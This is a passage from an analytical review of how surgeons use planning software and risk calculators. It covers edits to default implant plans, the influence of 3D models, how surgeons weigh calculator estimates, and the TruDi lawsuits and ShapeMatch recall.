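Knee surgeons who order custom guides have more reason to edit the default plan, because the manufacturer builds the guide from the plan they approve. Lambrechts and colleagues cite a study by Okada's team in which surgeons changed 91% of 45 default plans. They also cite Pietsch's team, who found that corrections took about eight minutes a case and concluded that surgeons who accepted the default blindly would have to make significantly more changes during surgery.

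Some evidence suggests that these edits improve the plan. In a study led by Schotanus, also cited by Lambrechts and colleagues, default plans predicted the implanted sizes in about 80% of cases and approved plans in more than 90%. Some of that gain may come from surgeons implanting the sizes they had already approved, rather than from better plans. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Surgeon Dominated Design Can Improve the Accuracy of Patient-Specific Instruments*, compared 10 knees cut with engineer-designed guides and 14 cut with guides that the surgeon had helped design. The average error in the bone cuts was 0.33 mm lower in the second group. That difference is very small, and practice could explain it, since the team treated that group second.

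Surgeons disagree widely about what needs editing. In *High intra- and inter-observer reliability of planning implant size*, Schoenmakers, Theeuwen and colleagues (2020) gave four senior surgeons the same 40 default knee plans, which a technician had prepared from MRI scans. Each surgeon reviewed every plan three times within two weeks, in random order and without seeing the earlier answers. The table shows how many of the 40 knees each surgeon changed.

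| Setting | Surgeon 1 | Surgeon 2 | Surgeon 3 | Surgeon 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Femoral size | 8 | 5 | 14 | 25 |
| Tibial size | 13 | 10 | 7 | 33 |
| Depth of the tibial cut | 36 | 40 | 1 | 19 |
| Forward or backward tilt of the femoral component | 18 | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| Sideways position of the tibial component | 37 | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| Rotation of the tibial component | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The default plans were identical, so the differences come entirely from the surgeons. Surgeon 4 changed the tibial size almost five times as often as surgeon 3. Surgeons 1 and 2 moved nearly every tibial component sideways, while surgeon 3 never did. Modification rates therefore depend heavily on who reviews the plan, and a rate from a single surgeon, such as the 0% for hips, is weak evidence about the software.

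Surgeons also disagreed with themselves. The four surgeons changed the size of a knee's femoral component in 52 instances, and in 39 of these the surgeon's three plans for that knee did not all have the same size. The same was true of 35 of the 63 instances for the tibial component. Many of these edits were evidently close calls that the same surgeon might not make again, so a surgeon who edits a third of plans has not necessarily found a third of them faulty.

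Schoenmakers and colleagues report excellent reliability for implant size, with intraclass correlations above 0.9 both within and between surgeons. Knees vary so much in size that an inconsistency of one size barely lowers the correlation. The researchers also acknowledge that a surgeon can score high by not editing the plan at all. Surgeon 3 made the fewest changes and had excellent reliability on all 14 settings.

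None of the four surgeons changed the rotation of either component or the backward slope of the tibial cut, so those three settings had perfect scores. The researchers attribute this to general consensus. That may be the reason, but surgeons who never checked the rotation would also have left it unchanged.

### Software that learns a surgeon's edits

Software can learn the corrections that surgeons make repeatedly and apply them in advance. Lambrechts and colleagues, two of whom worked for the planning company Materialise, trained a separate set of models for each of 39 surgeons. The models predicted the settings that the surgeon had approved, using the positions of landmarks on the bones, measurements such as how far the implant overhung the edge, the shape of the bones and the settings of the manufacturer's default plan. The researchers built the models from 70% of each surgeon's cases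 and kept the rest for testing.

The average number of corrections needed per plan fell from 7.13 to 3.76, a drop of 47%. The researchers report an improvement of 39.7%, probably because they averaged the 39 surgeons' individual percentages. Femoral size matched the approved plan in 82% of cases, compared with 68% for the manufacturer's default, and tibial size in 85%, compared with 73%.

The pattern of improvement suggests that the models mostly learned surgeons' habits. They helped most for surgeons who often made large changes to one particular setting (correlation 0.69). More cases from a surgeon made no difference, although every surgeon had at least 75. For two surgeons who rarely edited anything, the learned plans were no better than the manufacturer's.

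Fewer edits do not necessarily mean better plans, because the models were trained to reproduce whatever each surgeon had approved. Suppose a surgeon always makes the tibial cut 2 mm deeper than the default, which counts as four corrections of half a millimetre. A model that learns this habit makes all four unnecessary. That saves the surgeon some time, but if the deeper cut is bad for patients, the software now proposes it automatically, and the record no longer shows the edit that might have alerted a colleague.

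Defaults learned from a surgeon's past choices could also weaken the surgeon's review, because they will tend to repeat the surgeon's mistakes. The surgeon would disagree with the plan less often and so have less reason to take a second look. The software would seem more accurate while catching fewer of the surgeon's errors.

The surgeons never saw the learned plans. Lambrechts and colleagues calculated how far each one was from the plan the surgeon had approved after starting from the manufacturer's default. If that default had anchored the surgeon, the approved plan was already biased towards it. A surgeon who opened the learned plan might be anchored by it and make fewer than 3.76 corrections, or might change different settings.

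The researchers suggest removing patients with poor results from the training data, along with cases in which the surgeon departed significantly from the plan during surgery. This would give the models a better target than approval alone, though a poor result can have many causes besides the plan.

### Changes made during the operation

Surgeons often depart from a knee plan even after they have edited and approved it. *Preoperative difference between 2D and 3D planning* (Pflüger, Pedrazzini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 282 knee replacements done with guides made from CT scans. Surgeons adjusted the planned bone cuts in 60% of them, not counting changes of implant size. In the multicentre study *Does the use of patient-specific instrumentation improve resource use*, surgeons adjusted the cuts in 39% of operations and implanted the planned size for 83% of femoral and 81% of tibial components.

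*The impact of patient-specific instrumentation on unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* reports a randomised trial of partial knee replacement in which the patient-specific guides did not fit the bone in 3 of 23 patients. Surgeons used the planned femoral size in 91% of cases but the planned tibial size in 48%.

Some of the changes in Pflüger's study were foreseeable. The odds that a surgeon would adjust the leg's sideways alignment were about ten times higher if the leg was more than 7.8 degrees from straight before surgery. The researchers chose that cut-off from the same data, so the true effect is probably smaller. Surgeons can measure the deformity before approving the plan, and Pflüger and colleagues suggest adapting the plan for such patients in advance. The plans were also based on scans of patients lying down, on which the alignment differed from standing X-rays by an average of 2.9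 degrees.

It is harder to tell whether the adjustments helped. The final alignment missed its target by about 2.2 degrees on average, whether or not the surgeon had made an adjustment. But the researchers had moved the target to include any change the surgeon intended, so the result shows that surgeons hit their revised targets about as accurately as their original ones, without showing which target was better for the knee.

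Cebrián-Carretero, Borjas Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *B-onic Platform*, found a much lower rate at a Madrid hospital. They reviewed 308 digitally planned operations, mainly on the face, jaw and limbs. Surgeons departed from the plan in 11 of them (3.6%), compared with 12.2% in the hospital's earlier records. At least one of the researchers worked for the platform's developer.

The studies defined a change differently, which explains part of the gap between 3.6% and 60%. The Madrid team did not count minor adjustments that left the surgical strategy intact, whereas Pflüger and colleagues counted every change to the bone cuts. The Madrid team also excluded operations in which the surgeon did not use the printed models or guides, so its figures may leave out plans that surgeons abandoned. The Madrid surgeons had drawn up the plans with engineers in joint sessions and then checked them in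 a headset, so they had less reason to depart from plans that were largely their own.

### When a 3D model changes the surgeon's plan

Software that only displays anatomy can also change what surgeons decide. In *Interactive virtual 3D models of renal cancer patient anatomies*, Hyde, Berger and colleagues (2019) asked 25 urologists to plan the partial removal of five cancerous kidneys. The urologists saw each kidney at two points in the survey, once in CT scans with ordinary computer-rendered images and once in CT scans with a 3D model they could rotate. In *Both-Column Acetabular Fractures*, Leemhuis, Assink and colleagues (2023) asked 20 pelvic surgeons about 15 severe fractures of the hip socket. The surgeons first used X-rays and CT, then answered again a median of 38 days later with a 3D model as well. In *3D printing improves preoperative decision making for patient positioning*, Dust,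 Henneberg and colleagues (2025) tested printed models of 22 fractures at the top of the shin bone with 22 participants, 15 of whom were students or residents.

| | Kidney cancer | Hip-socket fractures | Shin-bone fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical approach changed | 19% | 37% | 31% |
| How sure participants felt | Median clarity of the anatomy rose from 3 to 5 out of 5 | Good confidence rose from 38% to 50% of decisions | Confident decisions rose from 44% to 60% |
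| Sign that the plans improved | Tumour located correctly: 76% before, 78% after | Agreement on approach (kappa): 0.05 before, 0.13 after | Match with the approach actually used: 30% before, 35% after |

In all three studies, participants became noticeably more confident, but their results on the available checks of their plans improved much less. The kidney study is the clearest example. With the model, the urologists found the anatomy far clearer but were hardly better at locating the tumour. In one patient's model, two separate arteries appeared fused because the scan's resolution was limited. For that kidney, the urologists' median confidence in their plan for clamping individual arteries still rose by a point, and they rated a partial removal as more feasible.

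Two-thirds of the changes in the kidney study were from open surgery to a keyhole or robotic operation, which could benefit patients. The study did not measure surgical outcomes, and Hyde and colleagues, some of whom were affiliated with the company that made the models, acknowledge that a changed approach is not necessarily better.

For hip-socket fractures, raw agreement on whether to operate did not fall after surgeons saw the 3D models, although kappa fell from 0.35 to 0.19. Kappa drops when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because chance agreement is then high. Surgeons recommended an operation in 89% of decisions before seeing the models and 93% afterwards. Based on these percentages and the kappa values, two surgeons picked at random would have agreed about 87% of the time before and 89% after.

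The surgeons' choice of approach is better evidence that the models did not settle the question. A surgeon can reach the broken socket from the front, from the back or from both sides. If the models had shown one correct approach for each fracture, the surgeons should have converged on it. Instead, two surgeons looking at the same model would have chosen the same approach about 63% of the time, compared with 57% by chance. Either several approaches were reasonable, so switching between them was no great improvement, or many of the surgeons were still wrong and had become more confident.

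Many of the changes may have had nothing to do with the models. Surgeons switched from the front approach to the combined one in 29 decisions and in the opposite direction in 35, and ordinary inconsistency would produce changes in both directions. Leemhuis and colleagues acknowledge this, but they did not ask anyone to judge the same images twice. In the study by Dust and colleagues, participants repeated the task with the same CT images at least four weeks later, and their agreement with their own earlier choice of approach had a kappa of only 0.36.

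If the pelvic surgeons were that inconsistent, they would have changed about 30% of their approaches without seeing anything new, and only 7 of the 37 percentage points would be due to the models. This is a rough estimate, since Dust's participants were less experienced and were planning for a different fracture, but it suggests that the 37% figure could greatly exaggerate the models' influence.

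Forgetting cannot explain the changes in the shin-bone study, because participants went straight from the scans to the printed model. But being asked again with a new object in hand can lead people to reconsider. Out of every 100 decisions, 31 changed, while matches with the approach used in the real operation rose by only about 5. At most 18 of the 31 changes could therefore have been towards that approach. Matching the real operation is also an imperfect test of a decision, since the treating surgeon may not have chosen the best approach.

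A few changes look like real corrections. For two of the hip-socket fractures, recommendations for surgery rose by 30% and 35% after surgeons saw the model. When the researchers re-examined these cases, they found that the CT slices had made the broken pieces look less displaced than they were. If those increases are percentage points, they represent 13 decisions, enough to account for the study's entire net shift towards surgery. The models may have made little difference for the other 13 patients.

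Surgeons changed their plans even more often in some virtual-reality studies. Queisner and Eisenträger (2024), in *Surgical planning in virtual reality*, reviewed 52 studies in which surgeons viewed a patient's anatomy through a headset. When surgeons made a plan from ordinary images and then reconsidered it with the headset, they changed 33% to 60% of plans. In a neurosurgical study that added the headset to normal planning, surgeons thought it might have influenced 2 of 49 decisions. The operations differed, but asking surgeons to commit to a plan and then revisit it probably reveals some changes that would otherwise go unrecorded and prompts others that would not have happened.

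The most informative of these studies report what kinds of changes surgeons made. In one study the review describes, Bakhuis and colleagues changed the plan for 26 of 50 patients who were having part of a lung removed. In seven, the headset view placed the tumour in a different segment of the lung. In five, the surgeons decided to remove less lung, and in 14 they decided to remove more. The first group is stronger evidence of benefit than the other two because a tumour's location can be checked. Pathologists confirmed that the surgeons had removed the whole tumour in 98% of patients, but the study had no comparison group to show what the original plans would have achieved.

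In another study in the review, two heart surgeons each reviewed ten children's complex heart defects. Their plans matched the operations the children had actually had in 75% of cases with scans on a screen, 85% with printed models and 95% in virtual reality. The difference between the screen and virtual reality is four decisions out of 20, and the surgeons may have remembered cases they had already studied in another format.

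A control group would make all these percentages easier to interpret. Researchers could have half of the surgeons review the original scans again without the model, then subtract the percentage who changed their plans from the percentage who did so after seeing the model.

### What a low modification rate can mean

Surgeons may leave nearly every default plan unchanged because the plans are good, because the software has learned each surgeon's preferences, as Lambrechts and colleagues' models did, or because the surgeons approve plans without really examining them. A surgeon who edits 5 plans out of 100 may have caught the only five faulty ones. But if 20 plans were faulty and the surgeon picked five to edit at random, about 19 faulty plans would go through.

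To separate these explanations, researchers need a plan the surgeon made without seeing the default and an independent panel's judgment of whether the default was sound.

| Explanation | Surgeon's own plan, made without the default | What the surgeon does with a faulty default |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans | Usually agrees with the default | Corrects it |
| Learned preferences | Usually agrees with the default, even when the panel finds fault with both | Approves it if it fits the surgeon's habits |
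| Unexamined approval | Often differs from the default | Approves it, despite having planned something better alone |

The most important measure is therefore how often surgeons edit faulty plans. A low overall edit rate is reassuring if they edit most of the faulty plans and few of the sound ones, but not if they edit both equally rarely. Good software produces few faulty plans, so researchers may have to plant errors to have enough to study. Showing other surgeons the defaults that the software learned from one surgeon would also help to identify preferences, because they would want to edit plans that the first surgeon accepts.

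Software logs can partly show whether surgeons check a plan before approving it. A surgeon who approves a plan after ten seconds cannot have checked the segmentation slice by slice. A long review is weaker evidence of a careful check, since people can look at an error without noticing it.

Using the existing CT scans alone, a panel of surgeons could choose a cup size for each of the 95 hips without knowing the planned or implanted size. If the panel tended to choose the implanted size in the 36 hips where the two differed, the need for a change was visible on the scan before the operation. If it tended to choose the planned size, the surgeon was probably responding to something that could only be found during the operation.

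## Risk calculators and the decision to operate

Surgeons use hip and knee planning software once the decision to operate has been made. Risk calculators inform that earlier decision, and they give a probability instead of a plan. In experiments, surgeons shown a probability often revise their view of the risk but seldom change their recommendation, so too little influence is as much a concern as too much. Most of this evidence comes from surgeons, who were often judging written cases, but two studies tested intensive-care or anaesthesia clinicians instead.

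### What a calculator takes in and returns

The Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System (SURPAS) needs only eight facts, such as the patient's age, whether they can manage daily life unaided and whether the operation is an emergency. Bronsert, Lambert-Kerzner and colleagues (2020) explain in *The value of the “Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System” (SURPAS)* that its developers built the system from a national US database of operations. SURPAS gives the risk of 12 outcomes, including death within 30 days and unplanned readmission, on a printed page the patient can keep.

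The American College of Surgeons' calculator, usually called NSQIP, lets surgeons mark a patient's risk as somewhat or significantly higher than its estimate, according to *Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators* (Huckaby, Dadashzadeh and colleagues, 2022). *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* describes POTTER, a phone app for emergency surgery that uses a decision tree in which each answer determines the next question. A factor can therefore strongly affect one patient's estimate and have no effect on another's.

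MySurgeryRisk takes its data directly from the hospital's electronic records. *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which was built from about 508,000 hospital stays at 14 institutions. It uses 99 items to predict intensive care, mechanical ventilation, kidney injury and death in hospital. At the researchers' chosen threshold, the model flagged 91% of the patients who died. But fewer than 1% of all patients died, so only about 4 in every 100 flagged patients did. A surgeon who treated the flag as a reason not to operate would turn away many people who would have survived. The model was also less reliable for patients transferred from other hospitals and those whose body chemistry was badly disturbed, for whom the decision is often hardest.

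Deciding whether to operate requires an estimate of what would happen without surgery, as well as the probability of dying after it. A 30% risk of death is a strong reason not to repair a painless hernia, but a weak reason not to repair a perforated bowel that would almost certainly kill the patient if left untreated.

### How well surgeons judge risk unaided

Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to the patients who turn out to have the bad outcome. Researchers measure it with the C-statistic, also called the area under the curve. If they pick one patient who died and one who survived, it is the chance that the one who died had the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how well the estimates match the actual rate:

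Mean calibration = average predicted risk ÷ actual rate

If 11 of 100 frail patients and 1 of 100 fit patients die after surgery, the overall death rate is 6%.

| Source of the estimate | Frail patients | Fit patients | C-statistic | Mean calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 22% | 2% | 0.72 | 2.0 |
| Calculator | 11% | 1% | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| Same figure for everyone | 6% | 6% | 0.50 | 1.0 |

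The surgeon ranks patients as well as the calculator does but estimates every risk at twice its real value. If this surgeon refuses to operate when the estimate exceeds 15%, all 100 frail patients go without surgery, although their real risk is 11%. Quoting 6% to everyone gives perfect mean calibration but doesn't help in deciding which patients to operate on.

Real surgeons tend to resemble the one in the example. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of 33,657 patients. In the eight studies that measured how well surgeons ranked patients by their risk of death around the time of surgery, C-statistics ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. Surgeons overestimated that risk in five of the six studies for which the reviewers could calculate calibration, with average estimates 1.5 to 2.2 times the actual rate. They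 were worse at ranking patients by their risk of complications (C-statistics of 0.64 to 0.78), and they did not consistently overestimate or underestimate that risk.

Surgeons may overestimate the risk of death partly because they are thinking further ahead than 30 days. In one study that gave them no time frame, their average estimate was almost double the death rate at 30 days but only 9% above the rate at 180 days. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a study of leg amputations, senior surgeons' separate estimate for 30 days was still 81% too high.

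In every study of deaths in the review, at least one calculator ranked patients by risk better than the surgeons did, but the average gain in the C-statistic was only 0.05. The largest gain, 0.13, came from a study of written cases, in which surgeons could not examine the patient. Huckaby's team asked 17 surgeons to record their estimates just before 150 emergency operations. Their C-statistic for deaths was 0.843, compared with 0.848 for POTTER and 0.815 for NSQIP.

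Huckaby and colleagues also report that the surgeons and both calculators underestimated deaths, which seems to contradict the review. However, they compared the actual death rate of 15% with the median estimate, which was 8.5% for surgeons. This comparison is a poor test of underestimation when a few patients face very high risks. If nine patients have a 1% risk and one has a 60% risk, the median is 1%, but the expected death rate is about 7%.

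Surgeons' judgement also adds information that calculators lack. In the five studies that combined the two in a single model, the C-statistic was on average 0.07 higher than for surgeons alone and 0.04 higher than for the calculator alone. At least one team tuned its combined model on the same patients it used for testing, so the true gain is probably smaller.

### Whether surgeons revise their estimates

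A formula can combine the two sources consistently, but a surgeon has to combine them by judgement. *Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery* (2023) reports a randomised trial, led by El Moheb, in which 30 surgeons predicted outcomes from written accounts of 150 real patients. Half the surgeons could see POTTER's predictions. The table shows the C-statistics.

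| Outcome | Surgeons alone | Surgeons with POTTER | POTTER alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.841 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Bleeding | 0.735 | 0.811 | 0.832 |
| Pneumonia | 0.753 | 0.803 | 0.837 |
| Dependence on a ventilator | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.928 |
| Septic shock | 0.820 | 0.712 | 0.816 |

For death, bleeding and pneumonia, seeing POTTER's predictions closed 60% to 78% of the gap between unaided surgeons and the calculator. For ventilator dependence, it closed almost none of a large gap, which looks like under-reliance. For septic shock, surgeons with POTTER did worse than either unaided surgeons or POTTER alone. Copying POTTER's predictions would have given them a score of 0.816. They may have followed it for the wrong patients, or the 15 surgeons in that group may have been worse at predicting septic shock to begin with.

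Intensive-care physicians changed their estimates less in a pilot study of MySurgeryRisk. In *Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment*, Brennan, Puri and colleagues (2018) had 20 of them estimate six risks for 150 past patients, then estimate again after seeing the algorithm's scores and the main reasons for them. (The 2026 paper on MySurgeryRisk calls these physicians surgeons.) Their first estimates had C-statistics of 0.47 to 0.69, so they did no better than guessing for at least one complication. The second estimates were slightly better for every complication except death, but only the gain for cardiovascular complications was statistically significant. The physicians also improved significantly for kidney injury and long intensive-care stays on a separate measure, which counts patients moved in the right direction between risk categories.

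The physicians were reluctant to lower their estimates for death and cardiovascular events. Brennan and colleagues suggest that failing to foresee such an event has heavy emotional and professional consequences. If so, surgeons may keep overestimating the risk of death even when shown an accurate number. The pilot had no group that estimated twice without the algorithm, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering each case.

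Working with real patients does not guarantee a larger gain in accuracy. In the Perioperative ORACLE trial, anaesthesia clinicians providing remote support for operations reviewed patients' records with or without machine-learning predictions. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports that the assistance did not improve the clinicians' own predictions.

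### Whether surgeons change the decision

In *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, a randomised trial led by Sacks, a national sample of surgeons judged the risks and benefits of operating and not operating. Some saw a calculator's figures with the written case, while others saw only the case. Surgeons who saw the figures estimated risk more accurately and varied less in their estimates, but they were no more or less likely to recommend surgery.

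A newer trial, *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior*, had the same result. It randomised 333 urologists to see risks as a graphic, as numbers or not at all. They then judged six cancer cases for which the best treatment was uncertain. Support for surgery ranged from 19% to 69% depending on the case but did not differ significantly between the three groups. For some cases, however, the groups differed in how they would prepare for surgery, such as whether to have the patient's heart or lungs checked first.

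The trial had just over 100 urologists in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in any one case. The total can also stay the same when individual decisions change, because a surgeon who had overestimated the risk might become more willing to operate while another who had underestimated it became less willing.

In the SURPAS pilot, Bronsert's team surveyed nine providers (seven surgeons and two nurse practitioners) and 197 of their patients about real decisions. The providers reported that the calculator's risk estimate affected the decision to operate in 3 of the 197 visits (1.5%) and the preoperative work-up in 9. Of the 165 patients who received printed estimates, 26 (15.8%) said the estimates affected their decision.

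The 1.5% is weak evidence that surgeons undervalue the calculator. Most of the patients were having planned, low-risk operations, and their median estimated risk of death was 0.1%, so the estimates rarely gave anyone a reason to cancel. In 37 visits the estimated risk was higher than the provider expected, and at least 34 of those decisions did not change. But the median estimated risk of death in that group was only 0.7%.

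The patients' figure is also ambiguous, because the survey did not record whether the estimate made them more or less willing to have surgery. More patients found the risk lower than expected (43) than higher (21), so many of the 26 may have felt reassured about an operation they already wanted. The median estimated risks for these 26 did not differ significantly from those for the other patients. Both percentages rely on people's own accounts of what influenced them.

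Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues propose a trial in which hospitals would start using MySurgeryRisk one after another in random order. They plan to compare complications, length of stay and use of resources. They would also need to count the patients whom surgeons decide not to operate on, because a hospital can lower its complication rate by turning away people who would have benefited from surgery.

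### Using a calculator to win the argument

Surgeons may open a risk calculator only after they know what they want to do. Rosen, Bader and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 emergency surgeons in one US health system for *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*. Surgeons said that when the best treatment seemed clear, they used the figures to persuade patients or to confirm their own estimates. One said that a calculator could "stack the deck against surgery", and another used calculators to talk many people out of operations. Others used them to show frightened patients that surgery was safer than it seemed.

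Some surgeons avoided the calculator's risk estimate because it could only make them feel worse about an operation they saw as unavoidable. But surgeons also said a calculator could change a decision. It helped them compare options for patients with many illnesses when several treatments were reasonable, and one surgeon said it might influence whether to rejoin the bowel or create a stoma. The surgeons gave these accounts to a colleague they knew, and Rosen and colleagues did not observe them at work.

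In the survey *Attitudes about use of preoperative risk assessment tools*, 25 of 120 surgeons used risk calculators most or all of the time, and 55 used them rarely or never. They named lack of time as the main barrier. They were more likely to use one for older patients or those with significant risk factors, and when they wanted to dissuade patients and families from surgery.

Selective use can make a calculator look more influential than it is. Suppose a surgeon wants to advise 50 patients against surgery, and the calculator would support that advice for 30 of them. If the surgeon opens it only when expecting support, and guesses correctly each time, only those 30 patients will see a result. The surgeon won't use it for the other 20, when it might have prompted second thoughts. A researcher who counted how often the surgeon and the calculator agreed would find 100% agreement, even though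 the calculator hadn't changed any recommendations.

The patients in this example might still defer to the calculator, since they cannot know that the surgeon chose when to use it. This selective use is particularly worrying when the surgeon wants to discourage surgery. Surgeons tend to overestimate the risk of death, so a well-calibrated calculator used for every patient would weaken the case against operating more often than it would strengthen it.

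### Why a probability may be easier to set aside than a plan

One hypothesis is that the difference lies in what happens if the surgeon does nothing. A default implant plan stays in place unless the surgeon edits it, whereas a risk estimate has no effect unless the surgeon acts on it. A plan also specifies an action, such as implanting a 52 mm cup, while a risk estimate of 12% leaves the surgeon to decide how much risk is too much. The surgeon can set that limit to suit a decision already made, and one patient's outcome cannot show that the estimate was wrong.

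The urologists' trial led to a follow-up study, *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, whose title summarizes the researchers' explanation. Gist is the overall meaning a person takes from information, such as "dangerous but necessary", and it can stay the same when the estimated risk falls from 20% to 12%. That could explain why figures changed the urologists' estimates but not their recommendations. Neither study included a drawn plan, so they don't show whether one would have had more influence.

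The difference could also be due to when surgeons see the software's output. They often consult a calculator after forming an opinion, but planning software may show them a finished plan before they have made their own. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show surgeons the same model's output for borderline patients as either a probability or a recommendation, before or after they make an initial decision. If the form matters, recommendations should influence more decisions than probabilities do, regardless of when surgeons see them. Some outputs would have to be wrong to test whether a more persuasive format also leads surgeons to follow more bad advice.

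Some of the surgeons Rosen's team interviewed wanted that more directive format, in which software identifies the treatment likely to work better for a particular patient. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review, argues that a prediction is useful in practice only if it is clearly linked to an action agreed in advance. For example, a hospital could assign a senior surgeon whenever the predicted difficulty passed a threshold. This rule would make the estimate harder to ignore, and a false alarm would take up only some of the senior surgeon's time. If the agreed action were to cancel the operation, a false alarm could deprive a patient of a treatment that would have worked.

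## Incident reports, recalls and responsibility for an approved plan

Once planning or navigation software is in ordinary use, its failures become known mainly through reports to regulators, recalls and lawsuits. This evidence comes from operations on real patients, so it is closer to practice than most of the experiments on wrong advice. But people file these documents to report a malfunction or claim damages, so they seldom show whether the surgeon trusted the software too much.

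### The TruDi lawsuits

The most prominent lawsuits involve navigation during surgery, not planning before it. The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software. A Reuters investigation, which Tuoi Tre News also published under the title *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined safety and court records on TruDi and other devices.

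One of the patients, Erin Ralph, had her operation on 23 June 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Erin Ralph*. A surgeon in Fort Worth, Texas, was widening her sinus opening with a small balloon and using TruDi to confirm where the instruments were. According to Ralph's lawsuit, the system "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, and an injury to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, led to a clot. Ralph had a stroke. In May 2023, the same surgeon was using TruDi when one of Donna Fernihough's carotid arteries "blew", according to her lawsuit, and she had a stroke that day. Both cases were still open when Reuters published its findings in February 2026.

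| Issue | What the lawsuits allege | What the companies answer | What Reuters could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the injuries | TruDi misled the surgeon, and its AI contributed | No credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to any injury | It could not verify the allegations |
| Safety of the new software | Acclarent rushed it out and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some features | Acclarent denies the allegations | Acclarent added machine learning in 2021, but the evidence on accuracy is under a court order |
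| Earlier warning | The surgeon told Acclarent of unresolved problems | Acclarent denies the allegations | It could not tell whether the surgeon gave a warning |
| Who made TruDi | Acclarent is liable | Acclarent only distributed the system | Acclarent promoted the AI features publicly |

Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Even if that is right, it does not explain why he was mistaken. The screen may have shown the wrong position, someone may have aligned the system badly with the patient's head at the start, or the surgeon may have misread a correct display.

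The AI's role is also unclear. According to Acclarent, the machine-learning features identify parts of the anatomy and find the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. TruDi had tracked instruments for about three years before it had these features. A court could therefore find that the screen showed an instrument in the wrong place without finding that the AI was at fault.

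FDA received eight reports about TruDi before the change, including one of an injury, and at least 100 afterwards, roughly nine times as many a year. Reuters doesn't give figures for how often surgeons used the system, so it is unclear whether the rate per operation rose. At least 10 of the later reports describe injuries, mostly in operations where the system allegedly gave the wrong location for an instrument. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replies that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

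*Dangerous Medical Device Recall*, a page by Morgan & Morgan, a law firm that represents injured patients, describes a Class 2 recall of TruDi software that could display incorrect guidance. The FDA uses that class for defects that may cause temporary or reversible harm. A recall would show that the software could display incorrect guidance, but not that it did so in either operation.

A surgeon planning a hip replacement can have days to check the software's output, whereas a sinus surgeon has seconds and cannot see an artery behind bone. The navigation screen also gives the surgeon no plan to edit or approve. The TruDi cases show how serious a wrong display could be, but they are little evidence of how often surgeons approve faulty plans.

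### ShapeMatch: an error that arose after approval

The recall of Stryker's ShapeMatch Cutting Guides is a better-documented case in planning. These patient-specific instruments for total knee replacement were on the market from May 2011 to November 2012. The software built a plan from the patient's scan, and the surgeon reviewed and set the plan's values through a web application. Stryker then made guides that fitted the patient's bones, with slots showing where to make the first cuts in the thigh bone and shin bone.

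The errors arose when the plan was turned into a cutting guide. In *FDA Classifies Voluntary ShapeMatch® Cutting Guides Recall as Class I Recall* (2013), Stryker acknowledges that some guides may not have matched the surgeon's planned settings or may have fallen outside the range the FDA had cleared. According to an FDA notice quoted by the law firm Schmidt Law, a software defect caused this. A separate defect affected the values displayed to surgeons, such as the depth of a cut.

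For example, a surgeon might approve a plan to remove 9 mm of bone and receive a guide whose slot would remove 12 mm. The surgeon could have reviewed the plan perfectly, because the screen showed the number the surgeon wanted. Automation bias at the approval stage cannot explain such an error. It could still play a part in theatre if the surgeon trusted the guide and ignored signs that the cut was too deep.

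According to Innolitics' *SHAPEMATCH CUTTING GUIDE*, which republishes the clearance file for the product's last version, Stryker offered a steel measuring tool that fitted into the saw slots and let surgeons compare the planned cuts with landmarks on the patient's leg before sawing. This check did not depend on the planning software, so it could reveal an error that the software had introduced. However, the tool was an accessory, and FDA cleared that version of the guide on 24 October 2012, two weeks before Stryker began the recall. Surgeons who used earlier guides may not have had the same tool.

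Hart Law, another law firm, writes that reports to FDA describe surgeons who found that a guide's settings were wrong and had to make changes to finish the operation. A surgeon who finds the error after the first cut can cut again if too little bone was removed, but can't put bone back if too much was. Surgeons probably missed some small errors, which may look like ordinary variation in the cut.

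Sources disagree on the number of injuries. Healio's *FDA classifies voluntary ShapeMatch Cutting Guides recall as Class I recall* (2013) reports 41 malfunctions and three temporary, reversible injuries. Schmidt Law claims "at least 44 injuries", apparently by adding the two figures. The actual number could be higher than three, since patients whose knees worked poorly may never have suspected the guide. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall ShapeMatch Cutting Guides* (2013) puts the recall in the most serious class despite the few reported injuries, because the classification reflects potential as well as reported harm.

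Regulators elsewhere described different faults. In *Recall for OtisMed ShapeMatch Cutting Guides, Stryker* (2013), Germany's regulator, BfArM, cited a deviation in production and insufficient surgical instructions. Australia's regulator, the TGA, also blamed the instructions, saying they did not explain clearly enough how to clear away bony growths and then position the guides. It added that, in a limited number of cases, the values on the web portal may have differed from those used to make the guide.

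According to the TGA, those patients should come to no extra harm because Stryker made every guide from the correct values, meaning those the planning software had calculated from the MRI scan. But the surgeon had seen different values on the portal and might have rejected the real ones. Even if every guide was good for the patient, it followed a plan the surgeon had not approved.

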